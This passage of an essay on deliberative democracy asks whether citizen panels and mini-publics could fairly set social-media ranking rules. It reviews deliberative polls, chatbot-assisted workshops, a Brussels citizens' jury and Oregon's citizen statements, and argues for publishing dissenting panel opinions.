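The Dallas and Colorado groups differed in several ways, including their mix of opinions and the Dallas groups' balanced materials, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered most. Fishkin, who devised deliberative polling, is also an author of both Dallas studies and of the study of 21 polls. However, a review by Myers and Mendelberg (2013), in *Political Deliberation*, also concludes that small-group deliberation can meaningfully affect people's policy attitudes and knowledge. A platform would do better to recruit panels widely, because a panel of people who had complained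 about angry posts would probably be more like the Boulder groups than the Dallas ones.

### Slowing the discussion down

Organisers can also try to improve people's thinking by slowing down discussion. *From Efficiency to Deliberation* (Ohren, Calderón Lüning and colleagues, 2026) describes the Digital Democracy Lab, which held workshops in Brussels, Madrid, Kraków and Dublin in late 2024 for about 70 people in total. Participants discussed how the EU could make the labour market fair as AI spreads, using a chatbot for information. Each group had to agree on a question before a facilitator typed it into the chatbot.

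This obstacle led several groups to discuss what they really wanted to know, and what their wording assumed, before they turned to solutions. The organisers also disclosed the chatbot's 30 sources. They showed participants how a quiz had sorted each of them into one of eight types, such as "technology skeptic", and how that type influenced the answers they received. Many participants objected that the types were crude and divisive.

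The evidence for these effects is observers' notes and facilitators' recollections. The researchers did not compare participants' knowledge or opinions before and after, and no other groups used the chatbot without the delays. The workshops therefore can't show that slowing down improved anyone's reasoning. A platform could test the idea by having half its user panels agree on joint questions for engineers while members of the other panels each ask their own. Ohren and colleagues warn that whoever designs the obstacles gains power over the discussion, so the panels should know why the delays are there.

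### The question a jury could not discuss

In *Deliberating the algorithmic future*, Pop Stefanija and Heyman (2026) used a citizens' jury in Brussels to see whether residents could work out ethical principles for a new technology, a job that usually falls to experts. The technology was an imaginary AI system that would decide which households got electricity during a shortage. The organisers selected 20 people from about 100 volunteers. Fourteen came to the first eight-hour session, 12 to the second and nine to the third.

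In one exercise, the jurors had to choose which of two invented households should get electricity. They talked about vulnerability and solidarity, and seemed to conclude that some of these choices might be too complex for an AI system. But the researchers had told the facilitators to discourage discussion of whether to use AI at all, because their project was about designing such a system. One juror complained afterwards that there had been "no debate about if AI is necessary".

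The jury produced seven principles, such as protecting privacy by collecting as little data as possible. Pop Stefanija and Heyman concede that these resemble the abstract principles that experts write. They think that aiming for consensus narrowed the debate, and that jurors struggled to be specific about a system that did not exist. Users deciding on a ranking rule would at least know feeds from experience. But a company could narrow their debate too, for instance by letting them discuss how much weight to give comments but not whether to rank posts by predicted behaviour.

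### Did anyone judge better?

| Study | Knowledge | Opinion change | Quality of reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| America in One Room | Tested, with gains | Measured against a control group | Not scored |
| Colorado groups | No result reported | Measured before and after | No result reported |
| Luskin and colleagues' 21 polls | Not the subject of the analysis | Measured before and after | Not scored |
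| Digital Democracy Lab | Not tested | Not measured | Observed informally |
| Brussels jury | No result reported | No result reported | Observed, not scored |

None of these studies shows that people made better moral judgments. Changing one's mind or moving closer to an opponent is not always an improvement. In the 1850s, a weekend that brought American abolitionists and slaveholders closer together might have made the abolitionists' judgment worse.

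Luskin and colleagues describe a better standard, the "full-consideration" attitude, which is the opinion a person would hold after unlimited reflection with unlimited information. It is much like an ideal version of reflected moral judgment. They accept that nobody can observe it, so researchers have to look for indirect signs.

The reasons people give are one such sign. In Dallas, support among Democrats for a national minimum wage of $15 fell from 82 to 59 per cent after people from different parts of the country raised concerns that a single figure ignored local conditions. Local conditions are relevant, though someone could consider them and still want the higher wage. The discussion of immigration had a more serious gap, because the organisers invited only registered voters. Many participants had undocumented relatives or acquaintances, but no undocumented immigrants could speak for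 themselves. Habermas would object that people who had to live under the policy could not answer the arguments for it.

Researchers could measure the quality of reasons directly. The Discourse Quality Index, available since 2003, scores how well speakers justify their claims and whether they respect opposing arguments. Researchers could also ask panel members to write out the best case against their own view before and after deliberating, and have judges score both versions without knowing which came first. Higher scores would not prove that anyone had reached the right conclusion, but they would be better evidence of improved judgment than a change in average opinion.

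### Why should everyone else accept the result?

Suppose 200 Facebook users deliberate for three weekends and vote to cut the comment weight from 10 to 2. Each panel member would represent at least ten million of Facebook's two billion users. The panel's rule would help select what all the others see, however carefully the 200 had reflected.

Lafont explains her objection to such blind deference in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020). A panel chosen by lot may resemble the public when it first meets. But if deliberation works, members learn and change their minds, so by the end they no longer think as the public does. If the decision binds people outside the panel, who missed that discussion, they have to accept a conclusion they might not have reached themselves.

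Suppose 80 of the 200 panel members favoured the cut at the start and 130 favoured it at the end, and that nobody turned against it. Of the 120 who initially opposed the cut, 50 changed their minds and 70 did not. A user who opposes the cut can't tell from this result whether she would have changed her mind too.

Fishkin replies that a panel need not bind anyone. In the follow-up to America in One Room, Fishkin and colleagues describe participants' judgments soon after deliberation as a recommendation about what should be done, so they see no great problem if opinions later drift back. This answers Lafont's objection where voters or elected politicians make the final decision, and she accepts that panels can usefully advise the public or challenge majority opinion. On a platform, though, the recommendation would normally go to the company, and users would have to defer to the company's decision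 rather than to the panel's. The drift would also be awkward for a binding rule, because many of the 200 might no longer support it within a year.

The political theorists Michael MacKenzie and Mark Warren argued in 2012 that people can have good reasons to trust a panel. Nobody can study every issue, and a panel chosen by lot has less to gain from the outcome than a company or a politician. But an honest panel may still have different values from the user who trusts it. It would help if the panel published what members with different starting opinions concluded, and why.

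Aytac defends citizen boards by arguing that they would take power from unaccountable companies, which also supports a binding panel. But being better than the company would not by itself give 200 people the right to decide for everyone.

Another response is to let far more people deliberate. Fishkin and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed Deliberation Day, a national holiday before a presidential election on which citizens would discuss the issues in small groups. Stanford's online platform has handled up to 1,000 people in 104 groups for a single event. But even a million participants would be only 0.05 per cent of two billion users, and they would need 100,000 groups of ten.

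Stolwijk, Oschatz and colleagues (2023) argue in *Refining Deliberative Standards for Online Political Communication* that good discussion in one place does not automatically make a whole society more deliberative. They suggest a less demanding role for platforms, in which recommender systems could do part of the work, such as collecting arguments and passing them on to citizens and their representatives. For example, a feed could show users the panel's main arguments even if it was a poor place to hold the panel's discussion.

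In Oregon, panels of about 20 citizens have studied proposed laws before a public vote. Each panel writes a one-page statement of its findings, with arguments for and against the proposal, and the state prints it in the official voters' pamphlet. In experiments, the political scientists Kristinn Már and John Gastil found that reading these statements made voters better informed. Readers can check some of the panel's reasons for themselves, but they don't take part in the discussion, which seems to have accounted for most of the change of opinion in deliberative polls.

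### Could agreement narrow later debate?

The panel's decision might leave users with less disagreement to learn from, even if they accepted it. This worry is separate from the circularity argument because it would arise even if earlier feeds had not influenced the panel's judgment.

Suppose the panel agrees to promote well-reasoned posts, and the new rule halves the views of posts that a classifier rates as poorly reasoned. Some users think blunt anger deserves a place in public debate, and they argue for it bluntly. Before the change, their posts make up 30 per cent of what people see about the issue. If all of these posts lose half their views and the rest are unaffected, the share falls to about 18 per cent. If a later panel, having seen less of this side, halves these posts' views again, the share falls below 10 per cent. This can happen even if both panels deliberate well and neither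 bans an opinion.

A rule that rewards elaborate arguments could also favour established positions. Stolwijk and colleagues point out that people with new views may not have had time to develop supporting arguments. Tenants without heating, for example, can have a just complaint months before anyone writes a careful case for changing the housing law. People who hold the established view lose something too, because, as Mill warned in *On Liberty* (1859), even a true opinion becomes "dead dogma" if people do not discuss it fully and often.

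Ranking by engagement also narrows what people see, and users never agreed to it. Some values that users agree on would widen the range. For example, a panel could reserve two posts in every ten for opinions that the reader seldom sees, although Stolwijk and colleagues note that many people dislike too much disagreement and may stop taking part. Agreed values seem most likely to narrow the range when they are also standards for how to argue, such as civility and reasonableness. People who object to those standards are likely to break them when they say so, and a rule based on the standards will then demote their objections.

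No study appears to have followed a feed through several rounds of collective decisions, so it is unknown how serious this problem is in practice. A platform could check by tracking whether the number of people who see criticism of the current rule falls faster than the number who write it.

### Keeping the losing arguments alive

Courts have a useful custom of publishing dissenting opinions. In 1896 the US Supreme Court upheld racial segregation in *Plessy v. Ferguson*, and only Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented. The court published his opinion with the majority's, so later opponents of segregation could cite it. In 1954 the court ruled that segregation in public schools was unconstitutional.

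The 70 panel members who voted against cutting the comment weight could likewise write their own statement. The platform would publish it beside the majority's reasons, list the options the panel rejected, and let users try the old rule. It would also need to exempt criticism of the ranking rule from demotion, or hardly anyone might see the dissent. The Brussels jury's list of principles shows the problem with publishing only what everyone agreed on, because the next jury can't learn from such a list where people disagreed or why.

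Most users would probably ignore published statements of dissent, but journalists, campaigners and the next panel could use them to reopen the question. A user who did read them could see whether the panel had considered her objection, and so would defer to it less blindly. Apart from the experiments in Oregon, the case for publishing dissent rests on argument rather than evidence.

### Four mechanisms and six conditions

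The table compares four kinds of participation by whether they improve the six conditions for reflected judgment. The first word in each cell is about participants (people who change their settings, vote, or sit on a panel or board), and the second is about everyone else. "Supported" means at least one study points to an improvement in the condition. "Argued" means there is a reasonable case but no good test. "Unknown" means there is neither, or the evidence or arguments conflict.

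Some of the evidence is thin. The evidence on individual controls comes from Mozilla's test of YouTube's buttons and Brady's experiment on Bluesky, where researchers, rather than users, chose the feeds. The evidence on members of mini-publics comes mainly from America in One Room, while the entry on pressure relies on Luskin and colleagues' finding that socially advantaged members did not routinely pull groups towards their own opinions. The only evidence on people outside a mini-public comes from Oregon. Nobody appears to have tested how serving on a standing body affects a person's judgment. Even where a mechanism improves a condition, people may not judge better as a result.

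| Condition | Individual controls | Aggregated votes | Mini-publics | Standing bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to what matters morally | Argued / Argued | Argued / Unknown | Argued / Argued | Argued / Argued |
| Adequate information and range of views | Unknown / Argued | Unknown / Unknown | Supported / Supported | Argued / Argued |
| A fairly accurate sense of what others think | Supported / Unknown | Argued / Argued | Argued / Argued | Unknown / Unknown |
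| Time and freedom from pressure | Argued / Unknown | Unknown / Unknown | Supported / Unknown | Argued / Unknown |
| Exchange of reasons with people who disagree | Unknown / Unknown | Unknown / Unknown | Supported / Unknown | Argued / Argued |
| Ability to revise one's view and act on one's own reasons | Supported / Unknown | Argued / Argued | Supported / Argued | Argued / Argued |
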